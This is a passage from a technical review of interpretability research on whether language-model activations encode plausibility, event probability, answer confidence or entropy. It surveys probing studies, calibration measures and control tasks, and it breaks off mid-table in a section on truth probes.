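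Sentence probability was a much worse guide to plausibility when the words differed. For pairs of sentences with nearly the same meaning, like the two about the laptop, people's ratings of the two sentences correlated at 0.90, but the models' scores correlated at only 0.27 to 0.56. Swapping the two nouns in a sentence can make it absurd, but this often changed the models' scores only slightly. Kauf and colleagues concluded that the raw probability of a description can't be used directly to measure plausibility.

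They also trained linear probes to separate plausible from implausible sentences. The probes were almost perfect on pairs like the teacher and the laptop, and less accurate on pairs like the nanny and the boy. A probe trained on the first kind failed on the second. It had probably learned which nouns can go with which verbs (laptops don't buy things), which doesn't help with nannies and boys.

Later studies disagree about how far to trust sentence probability. Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024), in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, tested three 7-billion-parameter models, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. Sentence probability was higher for the possible event than for the impossible one in 93–97% of pairs, and higher for the more likely of two possible events in 71–82% of the nanny-and-boy pairs. Asking the models directly gave inconsistent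 results. On the nanny-and-boy pairs, the tuned version of Mistral scored 84% with one prompt and 50%, or chance, with another.

In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) tested models on sentence pairs in which the impossible sentence uses a word more closely related to the context. In one pair, the first sentence says that a car "was given a parking ticket by the explorer", which is odd but possible. The second replaces "explorer" with "brake", which is impossible but closer in topic to cars. On pairs like this, every model tested gave the impossible sentence the higher probability at least half of the time, in both English and Mandarin. Increasing model size didn't help, as none of ten Pythia models, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, scored above chance on the English pairs at any point in training.

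These results are compatible. If two sentences contain the same words in a different order, most influences on their probability other than plausibility cancel out. Michaelov and colleagues instead replaced a word with one chosen to mislead. Sentence probability therefore tracks plausibility when researchers control the wording, though imperfectly. In *Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning* (2026), people chose one reading of ambiguous Turkish sentences 65% of the time when world knowledge favoured it and 26% when it didn't. A small Turkish model chose it 30% of the time in both cases.

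### Four categories of event

The parking-ticket pairs can test a probe, because one that recovered only sentence probability would fail on them. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, looking for directions in the activations that separate four categories of event. Their sentences came from *Shades of Zero* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025), for which 149 people sorted the events into the categories and another 50 rated how likely each event was, from 0 to 100.

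| Category | "Someone cooled a drink with…" | Meaning | People who agreed with the label | Average likelihood rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | "ice" | Possible and commonplace | 96% | 92.2 |
| Improbable | "snow" | Possible but not commonplace | 55% | 45.6 |
| Impossible | "fire" | Breaks a law of nature | 63% | 5.0 |
| Inconceivable | "yesterday" | Makes no sense in any possible world | 83% | 4.2 |

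Lepori and colleagues would call a laptop that buys a teacher inconceivable, whereas Kauf and Michaelov and their colleagues call it impossible.

People rated impossible and inconceivable events as equally unlikely, with no statistically detectable difference. A direction that separates these two categories must therefore represent something other than how likely people think an event is.

Sentence probability already distinguishes the four categories in this dataset. Hu and colleagues found that the average probability of the endings fell from each category to the next in all five neural models they tested. Word frequency doesn't explain this decline, because the inconceivable endings were the most common in ordinary text. Lepori and colleagues therefore needed other sentences to show that a direction encodes more than sentence probability.

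### Modal difference vectors

Lepori and colleagues call their directions modal difference vectors ("modal" refers to possibility and necessity). To compute the one for probable and improbable events, they:

1. took pairs of sentences that differ only in their endings, such as "ice" and "snow";
2. saved the activations at the full stop of each sentence, r⁺ for the probable one and r⁻ for the improbable one;
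3. averaged the differences over all n pairs: v = (1/n) Σ (r⁺ − r⁻).

They did this for all six pairs of categories. For each pair, they chose the layer that worked best on held-out sentences from the same dataset.

To classify a new pair, the method takes the dot product of each sentence's activations with v and labels the sentence with the larger product as the probable one. For example, if the differences for two training pairs are (3, 0) and (1, 2), their average is v = (2, 1). If a new pair then has activations (2, 5) and (3, 1), the products are 9 and 7, so the first sentence is labeled probable. Whatever the two sentences' activations share adds the same amount to both products and can't affect the result.

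They tested the vectors on three other datasets. One included biological impossibilities, such as being born with wings. The other two came from the same studies as the laptop and parking-ticket examples. For comparison, they also classified the same pairs using sentence probability, random directions, and principal components (the directions along which activations on Wikipedia text vary most).

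In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the difference vectors matched or beat sentence probability on all five pairs of categories in the new datasets, sometimes by a wide margin. Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* (2026) reports that the vectors distinguish even similar categories, such as improbable and impossible, with roughly 85% accuracy.

The methods differed most clearly on two kinds of misleading pairs, and only difference vectors did well on both. When the two sentences had the same words in a different order, difference vectors and sentence probability did best. When word association was misleading, as in "The scientific research was funded by the microscope" versus "by the traveler", difference vectors and principal components did best, and sentence probability was systematically wrong.

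This is good evidence that the activations hold information about kinds of event beyond the probability of the sentence, but it is less clear that this information concerns likelihood. The pairs with misleading associations all contain an improbable event and an inconceivable one, so a direction for whether a noun suits its verb could have been enough to distinguish them. Such a direction would have to be fairly general, because the inconceivable sentences used to build the vectors put abstract words like "yesterday" where a physical object belongs, while those in the test put objects where a person or animal belongs.

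Models with fewer than 2 billion parameters did worse on the new datasets. Sentence probability beat these models' difference vectors for probable and inconceivable events. Lepori and colleagues infer that no single direction in these models covers both kinds of mismatch.

The distinctions also appeared in a similar order from smaller models to larger ones, from earlier layers to later ones, and over the training of OLMo-2-7B. The vectors first separated inconceivable events from the rest, then probable events from impossible ones, then probable from improbable, and finally improbable from impossible.

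### Fit to human judgements

People often disagree about which category an event belongs to. To test whether the vectors reflect this, Lepori and colleagues gave each sentence three scores, one for each step from probable to inconceivable. From these scores, they predicted the share of people who chose each category, using a regression fitted to the other sentences. On all three datasets, the predictions were better than those made the same way from sentence probability, principal components or random directions. The table shows some results for Gemma 2 9B, from a task in which people classified events as possible or impossible.

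| "Someone is about to…" | Called it possible | Predicted from difference vectors | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "clean a road" | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| "clean a cloud" | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| "stay awake for 5 hours" | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| "stay awake for 5 days" | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| "stay awake for 5 years" | 5% | 25% | 60% |

The predictions refer to people's choices, although they look like event probabilities. The 67% estimates how many people would say that someone could stay awake for five days, even though the chance that a given person is about to do so is close to zero. Brown University reported Michael Lepori's remark that models assigned roughly 50% when people were evenly split between "impossible" and "improbable", and that figure also refers to people's choices.

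Comparing vector scores with people's likelihood ratings is a closer test of event credence. Scores along the probable–improbable vector correlated strongly with these ratings and less with the 14 other measures tested, which included grammaticality, emotional tone and sentence probabilities from GPT-2 XL. Scores along the improbable–impossible vector correlated with several measures, including likelihood, grammaticality and how easy the event is to picture. For the impossible–inconceivable vector, the correlation was mainly with how easy the event is to picture.

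However, Lepori and colleagues built the vectors from the same sentences that had the likelihood ratings, while most of the other measures came from a separate set of 2,000 sentences. Some correlation with likelihood was therefore almost guaranteed. If the ratings within the probable and improbable groups had a standard deviation of 15 around their averages of 92.2 and 45.6, a score that recorded only a sentence's group would have a correlation of 0.84 with the ratings. A better test would be whether the vector also ranks events by likelihood within a group, such as the improbable ones.

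Other work suggests that a plausibility direction might overlap with some related properties more than others. Grammaticality seems largely separate, since probes for it in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) lost an average of only 1.06 percentage points of accuracy when the test sentences were implausible. Logical validity overlaps more with plausibility. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) reports cosine similarities of 0.48 to 0.64 between the directions for the two properties in two Qwen models. Probes for whether a statement is true might also pick up plausibility.

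### Steering towards unlikely events

Lepori and colleagues tested whether models use these directions by steering Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B as they completed 30 sentences. Without steering, Gemma completed "Someone fed the child with a" with phrases such as "spoon" and "bottle of milk". Steering towards the impossible produced "new song", "video game" and "snake", and steering towards the inconceivable produced "smile". Other attempts failed, such as when Llama still completed "Someone hit the ball with a" with "bat" and "club" when steered towards the inconceivable.

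Lepori and colleagues measured success by how improbable the new text was under the unsteered model. The text became more improbable from one category to the next, as they had predicted. But this measure is again text probability, which the difference vectors were supposed to go beyond. Steering that merely disrupted the model would also produce improbable text, and they compared the results only with no steering, not with steering along random directions. They describe the evidence as preliminary. A more direct test would be to have people categorise the completions without knowing how each was produced.

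### Kinds of event and chances of events

Even a perfect classifier of the four categories would not recover event credences, because it would label both an event with a 10% chance and one with a 0.01% chance improbable. The vectors do give each sentence a continuous score, but nobody has shown that equal differences in score correspond to equal differences in probability or log-odds.

The categories also describe how common a type of event is, whereas a forecast concerns a particular event within a particular time. People rated how likely it is "for someone to" cool a drink with snow. If one drink in 10,000 is cooled this way, snow is improbable for any one drink, but someone somewhere will almost certainly use it today. Conversely, volcanic eruptions are common, but a particular volcano may have only a 2% chance of erupting by June. A direction that represents how common a type of event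 is could therefore give a high score to an event to which a well-informed model would assign a low probability.

The directions might also track the genre of the text. Impossible events are common in fairy tales, and encoding the genre would help a model predict the sentence that follows one. Such a signal would separate possible from impossible events without estimating how often they occur.

### Sparse features for likelihood

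Sparse autoencoders could in principle find a feature for likelihood or possibility without labelled pairs, but no published study seems to have tested such a feature against the frequencies of real events. The closest work is about a model's uncertainty. *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to study how uncertainty relates to correctness, and *Feature Rivalry in Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) examines how features compete when a model is uncertain.

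A feature's label alone would not show that the feature encodes likelihood. A likelihood feature should respond differently to "She drew the ace of spades from a full deck" and "She drew a red card from a full deck", which have chances of 1/52 and 1/2. It should also respond in nearly the same way to events that have the same chance but are worded differently.

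## What goes wrong when one quantity is taken for the other?

In the first four mistakes below, a sound measurement of one quantity leads to a false conclusion about another. The fifth mistake is to reject a useful measurement because it doesn't measure something else.

### Using answer confidence as an event's probability

Suppose a model answers "Yes" or "No" to whether each of 1,000 volcanoes will erupt this year, and each has a 5% chance of erupting. A well-informed model answers "No" every time. Its confidence in each "No" is 1 − 0.05, so a probe that recovers answer confidence perfectly gives 0.95 each time. A reader who mistakes this number for the probability of an eruption will expect 950 eruptions instead of 50.

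| Reading of the probe's 0.95 | Predicted | Observed | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the answer is right | 950 right answers | 950 | 0.05 |
| Chance of an eruption | 950 eruptions | 50 | 0.86 |

In the second row, each of the 950 quiet volcanoes contributes 0.95² = 0.9025 and each of the 50 eruptions contributes 0.05² = 0.0025, so the average is 0.8575. Someone who knew nothing about volcanoes and gave each a 50% chance would score 0.25.

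Comparing the probe's outputs with whether the model's answers were right wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the probe is perfectly calibrated by that standard. Subtracting every output from 1 would correct the outputs for this dataset, but not for one that also contained likely eruptions, because the model would answer "Yes" to those with the same confidence.

A related mistake is to read the probability a model assigns to the word "Yes" as the probability of an event. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) tested this reading in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, using the hospital records of 660 patients, of whom 43% had sepsis, 16% had arrhythmia and 11% had congestive heart failure. They turned each patient's vital signs and laboratory results into text, asked Mistral-7B and Llama3-70B whether the patient had each condition, and converted the logits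 for "Yes" and "No" into probabilities.

The resulting probabilities of disease were always between 0.323 and 0.337. A probability of 0.33 would mean about 218 of the 660 patients had heart failure, but only about 73 did. The average AUROC was 0.50, so the probabilities were also no better than chance at telling sick patients from healthy ones. The calibration error was lower for sepsis (0.07 for both models) than for heart failure (0.21 and 0.25), but only because the base rate of sepsis is closer to a third.

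Asking the models to state a probability didn't help (AUROC 0.51). A classifier that Gao and colleagues trained on the models' final-layer activations did much better, and for sepsis it nearly matched one trained on the raw records. But the activations came from prompts that contained those records, so the classifier could have learned the risks from the diagnoses in its training data. Its success doesn't show that the models had a good estimate and failed to report it.

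### Treating a gap between probe and output as hidden knowledge

When a probe is more accurate than a model's own answers, the reason may not be that the model knows the truth but says something else. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) looked for other explanations in *Cognitive Dissonance*. They got answers from two early models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, both by comparing the probabilities that each model gave to the possible answers and by training a linear probe on its final-layer activations to tell right answers from wrong ones. The table shows the percentage of questions that each method got right.

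| Questions | GPT2-XL output | GPT2-XL probe | GPT-J output | GPT-J probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions from web searches) | 61.8 | 62.9 | 61.8 | 62.5 |
| SciQ (science exams) | 76.1 | 78.8 | 84.1 | 88.6 |
| CREAK (true and false claims) | 51.1 | 63.5 | 50.4 | 71.0 |

They then sorted the disagreements by how confident the output and the probe were. Following earlier work, they used "deception" for cases where the output was confidently wrong and the probe confidently right, but they didn't claim that the models intend to deceive. Such cases were common only on CREAK, where the probe also made many errors. Most other disagreements arose because either the output or the probe had low confidence.

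Liu and colleagues attribute the probes' success largely to better calibration on uncertain answers. If the output gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.95 and the probe gives it 0.45, the probe narrowly gets the question right. On other questions the output did better than the probe, and a weighted average of the two raised GPT-J's accuracy on SciQ to 90.5%.

Training is another likely cause of the gap, because the probes learned from thousands of labelled answers and the models saw no examples. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, its output beat the original model's probe by 6.9 percentage points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, though it was 1.7 points worse on BoolQ. They also used only one prompt for each dataset and expect a better one to change the results, especially on CREAK, where the output was barely better than chance.

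Wagner and Abend object that the study assumes response probabilities should ideally match the probability of being correct. If a model always gives its best guess, a response probability of 1 alongside a probe output of 0.6 does not indicate dishonesty. This objection accounts for differences in degree, but not for cases where the model answers "yes" and the probe gives "no" the higher probability. If the probe is right about which answer is more likely, a model that gives its best guess should have answered "no".

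*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) found another gap of this kind. It trained one probe to predict the correct option and another to predict the option the model would choose. The first was consistently more accurate than the model's own answers, while the second often predicted the model's choice with over 90% accuracy. The activations therefore carried information about both the correct option and the model's choice, which sometimes differed.

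Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, tested how much of such a gap requires access to the activations. They gave Qwen3-0.6B 1,200 logic problems and asked whether each conclusion followed from its premises. The model answered "YES" every time, although half of the conclusions did not follow. A linear probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, which suggests that the activations contained information that the answers didn't show. However, the difference between the model's logits for "YES" and "NO" already had an AUROC of 0.89.

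The logit difference was always positive, so the model always answered "YES". Suppose the difference is 5 for a valid conclusion and 2 for an invalid one. The model answers "YES" to both, but subtracting 3 leaves 2 and −1, which gives the right answers. Subtracting a single fitted number raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%. In an 8-billion-parameter version, the probe's AUROC was only 0.008 higher than that of the logit difference. Part of the small model's signal also had nothing to do with logic. A probe on activations for the conclusions without their premises had an AUROC of 0.82, probably because many of the invalid conclusions sounded implausible.

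The best evidence for hidden knowledge comes from comparing several answers to the same question. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) warn that a probe can separate right statements from wrong ones by detecting uncertainty, even if the model doesn't know the right answer. They therefore sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 factual questions, added the right answer if it was missing, and measured how often a right answer scored higher than a wrong one. Calibration doesn't affect this measure, and neither does a signal for the question's difficulty, which would be the same for every answer.

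On average across three models, the probe did 40% better than the best score based on output probabilities, with gains ranging from 14% for Llama-3-8B to 57% for Gemma 2 9B. One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76. The probe ranked the correct answer, "Volvo Buses", first, even though it never appeared in 1,000 samples.

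Part of this advantage could come from the probe's training on other questions about the same four types of fact, such as manufacturers and spouses. But miscalibration and a general bias towards one answer can't explain it. Even so, a model may be able to recognise an answer it can't produce, so hidden knowledge of this kind isn't dishonesty.

### Calling consistent answers overconfident

Researchers often call a model overconfident when an answer's share of the samples exceeds the chance that the answer is right. Wagner and Abend consider this a category error because, to maximise accuracy, a model should give its best guess every time, however doubtful that guess is. One of the papers they criticise, *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024), examines whether models hedge when they are unsure.

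Yona and colleagues compared two numbers for each answer. Decisiveness is the probability that a reader would give the answer judging only by how it is worded, so "I think" lowers it. Intrinsic confidence is the share of 20 further samples that don't contradict the answer. The answer's faithfulness is

1 − |decisiveness − intrinsic confidence|

Suppose someone asks when Mark Bils was born, and a model's best guess has a 60% chance of being right. If the model gives that date in every sample, its intrinsic confidence is 1. Stating the date without a hedge then gets a perfect faithfulness score of 1. Adding a hedge that readers take to mean "60% likely" lowers the score to 0.6, and Yona and colleagues would count it as unnecessary hedging, even though it gives readers the correct probability. In such a case, Wagner and Abend are right that the measure conflates two quantities.

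Their argument weakens the study's main finding less, because that finding concerns answers that varied. Yona and colleagues tested five GPT and Gemini models on two sets of factual questions. Unless the prompt asked for hedges, the models expressed no uncertainty, even when their sampled answers contradicted each other. Average faithfulness, with every level of intrinsic confidence weighted equally, was between 0.52 and 0.57, while a model that is always decisive would score 0.5. Asking for hedges raised the best result only to 0.70, and the hedges often didn't match the models' intrinsic confidence.

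These models had not settled on a single guess, so aiming for accuracy doesn't justify stating their answers without hedging. Wagner and Abend expect training for accuracy to make an answer's share of the samples higher than its chance of being right. If they are right, an answer supported by 12 of 20 samples probably has less than a 60% chance of being correct, and stating it without hedging is even less justified than it appears from Yona and colleagues' figures.

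They could also reply that wording matters whatever the ideal response distribution is, because people do take a flat assertion as a sign of confidence. In a user study in *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), 25 participants saw difficult questions about capital cities, each with the opening words of an AI system's answer, and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up later. They relied on plain statements such as "It's…" nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers that began with an expression of certainty. When the answer began with an expression of doubt, they chose to look it up about 90% of the time. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) used the same method and found that people relied more on strongly worded answers in every language tested.

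This reply is a good reason to match a model's wording to its answer confidence, but a weaker reason to match it to the consistency of its samples. People deciding whether to look something up want to know whether the answer is right, not whether the model would repeat it. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) nevertheless proposes that "I am confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer again. It argues that models may be unable to tell their errors from their correct answers but can in principle report their own uncertainty. But a model that always gives its best guess would repeat the same answer each time it was asked, so "I am confident" would be true of every answer it gave.

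Comparing a model's wording with its accuracy can show that the model is overconfident without any assumption about its response distribution. Zhou and colleagues did this with nine models on multiple-choice exam questions. When the models expressed certainty in an answer, they were wrong 47% of the time.

### Reading token entropy as belief about the world

Low entropy means the next token is predictable, which doesn't make the event it describes likely. Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, told GPT-4.1 to flip a coin and reply only with the result. The token "heads" had a probability of about 1.0, and the entropy was 0.0002 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin. When they told it to roll a die, "4" had a probability of 0.96. In follow-up chats the model described the correct distributions, so the probability of the token "heads" was not its estimate of how often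 coins land heads. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) describes the same mismatch and notes that models often amplify human biases when they imitate coin flips.

High entropy doesn't have to reflect doubt about the world. When Toney-Wails and Wails asked GPT-4.1 to pick a Shakespeare play, the entropy was 0.89 bits. Adding "uniformly at random" to the request raised it to 2.98 bits. Every reply was a real play. The extra words changed how the model was supposed to choose without changing what it knew about Shakespeare.

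Variety in wording has a similar effect. A model that is almost sure a volcano will stay quiet could spread its reply evenly over ten ways of saying so. If each began with a different token, the next-token entropy would be 3.32 bits. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, removes this kind of spread because it is the entropy of the response distribution, not of the next token. It wouldn't help with the plays, because "Hamlet" and "Macbeth" are different answers.

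### Rejecting a correctness probe because it doesn't measure credence

A correctness probe that fails to measure event credence can still predict errors, as it was trained to do. Even a probe that detects only how hard a question is can help users decide which answers to check. Gekhman and colleagues used their probe to choose among the 1,000 sampled answers to each question. Average accuracy was 23.7% with the probe, compared with 22.0% when they took the most common answer and 21.2% when the model chose the most probable token at each step.

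How useful such a probe is depends mainly on how well it ranks right answers above wrong ones. Yona, Geva and Matias report that measures of confidence on factual questions typically have an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a model that gets 75% of its answers right and has a well-calibrated confidence score with an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its error rate to 5% by declining to answer when confidence is low, the model would have to withhold 52% of its right answers. An AUROC of 0.85 would reduce that share to about 28%, and reducing it below 5% would require an AUROC of at least 0.95.

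## How can one test which quantity a probe recovers?

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four criteria for calling something inside a language model a belief. The criteria can be met to different degrees, and they apply to credences as well as all-or-nothing beliefs.

| Criterion | Requirement | For an event-probability probe |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The readings are mostly right on questions that the model should be able to answer | The readings get a good Brier score |
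| Coherence | The readings obey the laws of probability and survive rewording | An event and its negation add up to 1 |
| Uniformity | The same way of decoding works for every subject | One direction serves for dice, volcanoes and elections |
| Use | The model relies on the representation to decide what to write | Changing the representation changes forecasts and choices |

Accuracy is hard to test on forecasts. Herrmann and Levinstein would use only settled questions, which excludes most claims about the future. Games of chance, such as those in the dice study, avoid this problem.

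No single criterion is enough, they argue, and part of their evidence comes from their own earlier experiments with probes for truth.

### Truth probes and negation

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt two kinds of probe that other researchers had designed to detect whether a model takes a statement to be true. Azaria and Mitchell's probe is a small neural network trained on statements such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya", each labelled true or false. Levinstein and Herrmann trained such probes on activations from three late layers of LLaMA 30B and tested each on a topic it had not been trained on. The probes classified 69–97% of the statements correctly.

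Because the training statements contained hardly any negations, Levinstein and Herrmann wrote negated versions of some statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated versions were true. The table gives the range of accuracy across the three layers.

| Test statements | Scientific facts | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Original statements | 81–83% | 72–77% |
| Negated, with no negated statements added to the training | 37–41% | 43–56% |
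| Negated, after training on the originals and on negated statements about the other topic | 53–60% | 57–63% |

Even probes trained on both the original facts and hundreds of negated statements about companies did little better than chance on the negated facts.

The second kind of probe needs no labels. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), the method of *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), takes pairs made up of a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻. It trains a probe P to minimise the average of

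[1 − P(x⁺) − P(x⁻)]² + min[P(x⁺), P(x⁻)]²

The first term rewards coherence, and the second stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. In Levinstein and Herrmann's tests, CCS probes reached a low loss but an accuracy of only 50–57%. At two of the three layers, their average output was at least 0.97 for statements without a negation and at most 0.04 for negated ones. The probes had learned to detect negation, which keeps both terms low without any information about truth.

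CCS would be a poor way to recover credences. Outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 for a statement and its negation give a loss of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.0001, so training pushes the outputs towards 0 and 1 whatever the model's credences are. *Discovering Latent Knowledge* leaves the calibration of its probabilities to future work. The sign flip in the dice study enforces coherence without a loss term that favours extreme outputs.

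Levinstein and Herrmann also object, more generally, that many quantities besides credence are coherent. For example, the probability that a statement is true and commonly believed and the probability that it is false or not commonly believed also sum to 1. Answer confidence is not coherent, since an event and its negation can both get 0.9. A coherence test can therefore rule out answer confidence, but it can't establish that a probe recovers credence.

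### Five tests and what each quantity predicts

The table below shows how three quantities should behave in five tests. In every test except the fourth, the questions are yes/no, the model gives the more likely answer, and its token probabilities for "Yes" and "No" equal its credences. That last assumption matters only for the entropy column. In the fourth test, the question asks for a probability and the model reliably writes the right one.

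| Test | Event credence | Answer confidence | Token entropy, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negate events with credences of 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9 | Becomes 0.9, 0.7, 0.3, 0.1 | Stays at 0.9, 0.7, 0.7, 0.9 | Stays at 0.47, 0.88, 0.88, 0.47 |
| Fit a probe to the outcomes of events below 0.5, then apply it to one at 0.8 | Probe gives 0.8 | Probe gives 0.2 | Probe gives 0.2 |
| Match two events on entropy, one at 0.1 and one at 0.9 | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.47 and 0.47 |
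| Ask for the probability of dice rolls with chances of 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6 | 0.17, 0.50, 0.83 | Near 1 each time | Near 0 each time |
| Add evidence that raises an event from 0.1 to 0.5 | Rises from 0.1 to 0.5 | Falls from 0.9 to 0.5 | Rises from 0.47 to 1 |

The negation test has more than two possible results, because a probe may also ignore the word "not" or detect nothing else. An event at 0.1 and another at 0.9 are enough to tell the four cases apart:

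| What the probe recovers | The two events | Their negations |
|---|---|---|
| Event credence | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.1 |
| Answer confidence | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.9 |
| The event described, ignoring "not" | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.9 |
| Only whether the sentence has a "not" | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Levinstein and Herrmann's supervised probes came closest to the third pattern when trained without negated statements. Their accuracy fell below 50%, which means they often classified a statement and its negation the same way. The CCS probes mostly followed the fourth pattern. A probe whose output doesn't change under negation could therefore be recovering answer confidence or failing to detect the negation. Wordings without "not", such as "the volcano will stay quiet", help to distinguish these explanations.

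The second test uses different base rates for training and testing. If the credence p is below 0.5 for the training events, it equals 1 − c, where c is the answer confidence, so a probe that recovers c will learn to output 1 − c. For a test event with a credence of 0.8, c is also 0.8, so the probe outputs 0.2 instead of 0.8.

Matching on entropy applies the narrow entropy band of Ahdritz and colleagues to events, but it doesn't separate answer confidence from entropy. To separate them, a researcher could ask the same question twice, once requesting a one-word reply and once a reply in the model's own words. Allowing free wording should raise the entropy but leave confidence in the answer unchanged.

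The evidence test is informative only if the event stays fixed, which a yes/no question ensures. The evidence should also raise the credence past 0.5, because up to that point entropy rises with credence, and a probe for entropy could be mistaken for one for event probability. As the credence rises from 0.5 to 0.9, entropy falls back to 0.47 bits and answer confidence climbs back to 0.9.

Published event probes have faced only parts of this battery:

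| Probe | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dice rolls (Zhu and colleagues) | Negation, known odds | The two readings nearly added up to 1, as the training required, but were no more accurate than stated probabilities |
| News forecasts (Sarfati and colleagues) | Added and removed evidence | The output usually moved with the stated probability, but the model could change its answer, so the event was not fixed |
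| An opponent's choices (Sobotka and colleagues) | Known odds | The probe beat the model's own estimate, but a predictor fitted to the game history did almost as well |
| A user's preferences (Tsvilodub and colleagues) | Known odds, new evidence in each round | The probe worked much better in two further-trained models than in the original, where it recovered almost nothing |

Researchers don't seem to have tested any published event probe with the base-rate shift or the entropy match. They also don't seem to have applied a correctness probe to forecasts of both an event and its negation, although this would need no new method.

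### Can the probe learn the task by itself?

A probe could pass some of these tests by memorising its training examples or by doing the calculation itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random label, so that "dog" might count as an adverb wherever it appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising each word's label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

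A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A nonlinear probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised the selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered its accuracy by 0.1 points. An equivalent control for events would give each volcano a random label and test the probe on new questions about the same volcanoes. A high score would mean that the probe can memorise volcanoes by name.

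Other researchers have objected to this control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same label, so the best model for the control simply memorises each word's label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran control tasks on a randomised model and found much lower accuracy. The control score therefore depends on both the activations and the probe, so selectivity is safest for comparing probes that read the same activations.

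Another control shuffles the labels but keeps the base rates. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes that predict success from hidden states taken at different positions. Some positions have higher success rates than others, so a probe could do well by identifying the position. The paper therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes outperformed their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

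With forecasts, a researcher could train a control probe on outcomes shuffled within each topic. Suppose half the questions were about elections and half about companies, and they resolved "Yes" at the rates in the KalshiBench sample, 20.8% for elections and 60.0% for companies. A probe that detected only the topic would have an AUROC of about 0.70. The control probe could reach the same score, so the selectivity would be zero.

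In artificial tasks, the gap between real probes and controls can be very wide. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffled labels across whole sequences in a task about parity (whether a count is odd or even). Average control accuracy stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real probes were at least 99.97% accurate. Forecasting probes are unlikely to show so wide a gap, because even when 0.7 is the right credence for an event, predicting that it will happen is correct only 70% of the time.

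### Does the probe do the calculation?

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, looked for signs that probes were doing the arithmetic themselves. They asked a 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 to add two three-digit numbers and read the activations at the equals sign. One set of probes predicted the first digit the model was about to write, and another predicted the first digit of the correct answer. In the later layers, the best probes of both kinds were right more than 90% of the time.

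A probe for the correct answer might extract the two numbers from the activations and do the addition itself. To test this, Sun and colleagues trained probes at layer 5 to recover the digits of the two numbers, and reached 88–100% accuracy. Yet probes could predict the correct answer well only in much deeper layers. If the probes were doing the addition, they should have succeeded as soon as the numbers were available. Sun and colleagues cautiously conclude that the probes refine partial and noisy information about the result. Their test is imperfect, because reading off a digit is easier than adding, and a probe may fail to learn addition from a few hundred examples. Sobotka and colleagues ran a more direct control by fitting a predictor to the game history itself.

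The arithmetic study also shows how to separate a hidden estimate from the answer the model is about to give. None of the five tests above can do this if the model always states its credence. Sun and colleagues chose their sums so that the model got half the first digits wrong. A probe that detected only the model's upcoming answer would then have predicted the correct digit about half the time, well below the 90% they found. The dice study lacks such a comparison. A researcher could add one by selecting rolls for which the model's average stated probability is far from the true one, then checking which of the two the probe's output follows.

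### Truth, text probability and the "likely" dataset

A probe trained on true and false statements might recover only how probable the text is. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tested this with a dataset called "likely", which contains 10,000 pieces of text that make no factual claim. Each text ends with either LLaMA-13B's most probable next token or its 100th most probable. A probe trained on these texts learns to detect probable text without any labels for truth.

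Marks and Tegmark then applied that probe to true and false statements. They had measured how truth correlates with the probability that LLaMA-2-70B gives to each statement:

| Statements | Original | Negated |
|---|---|---|
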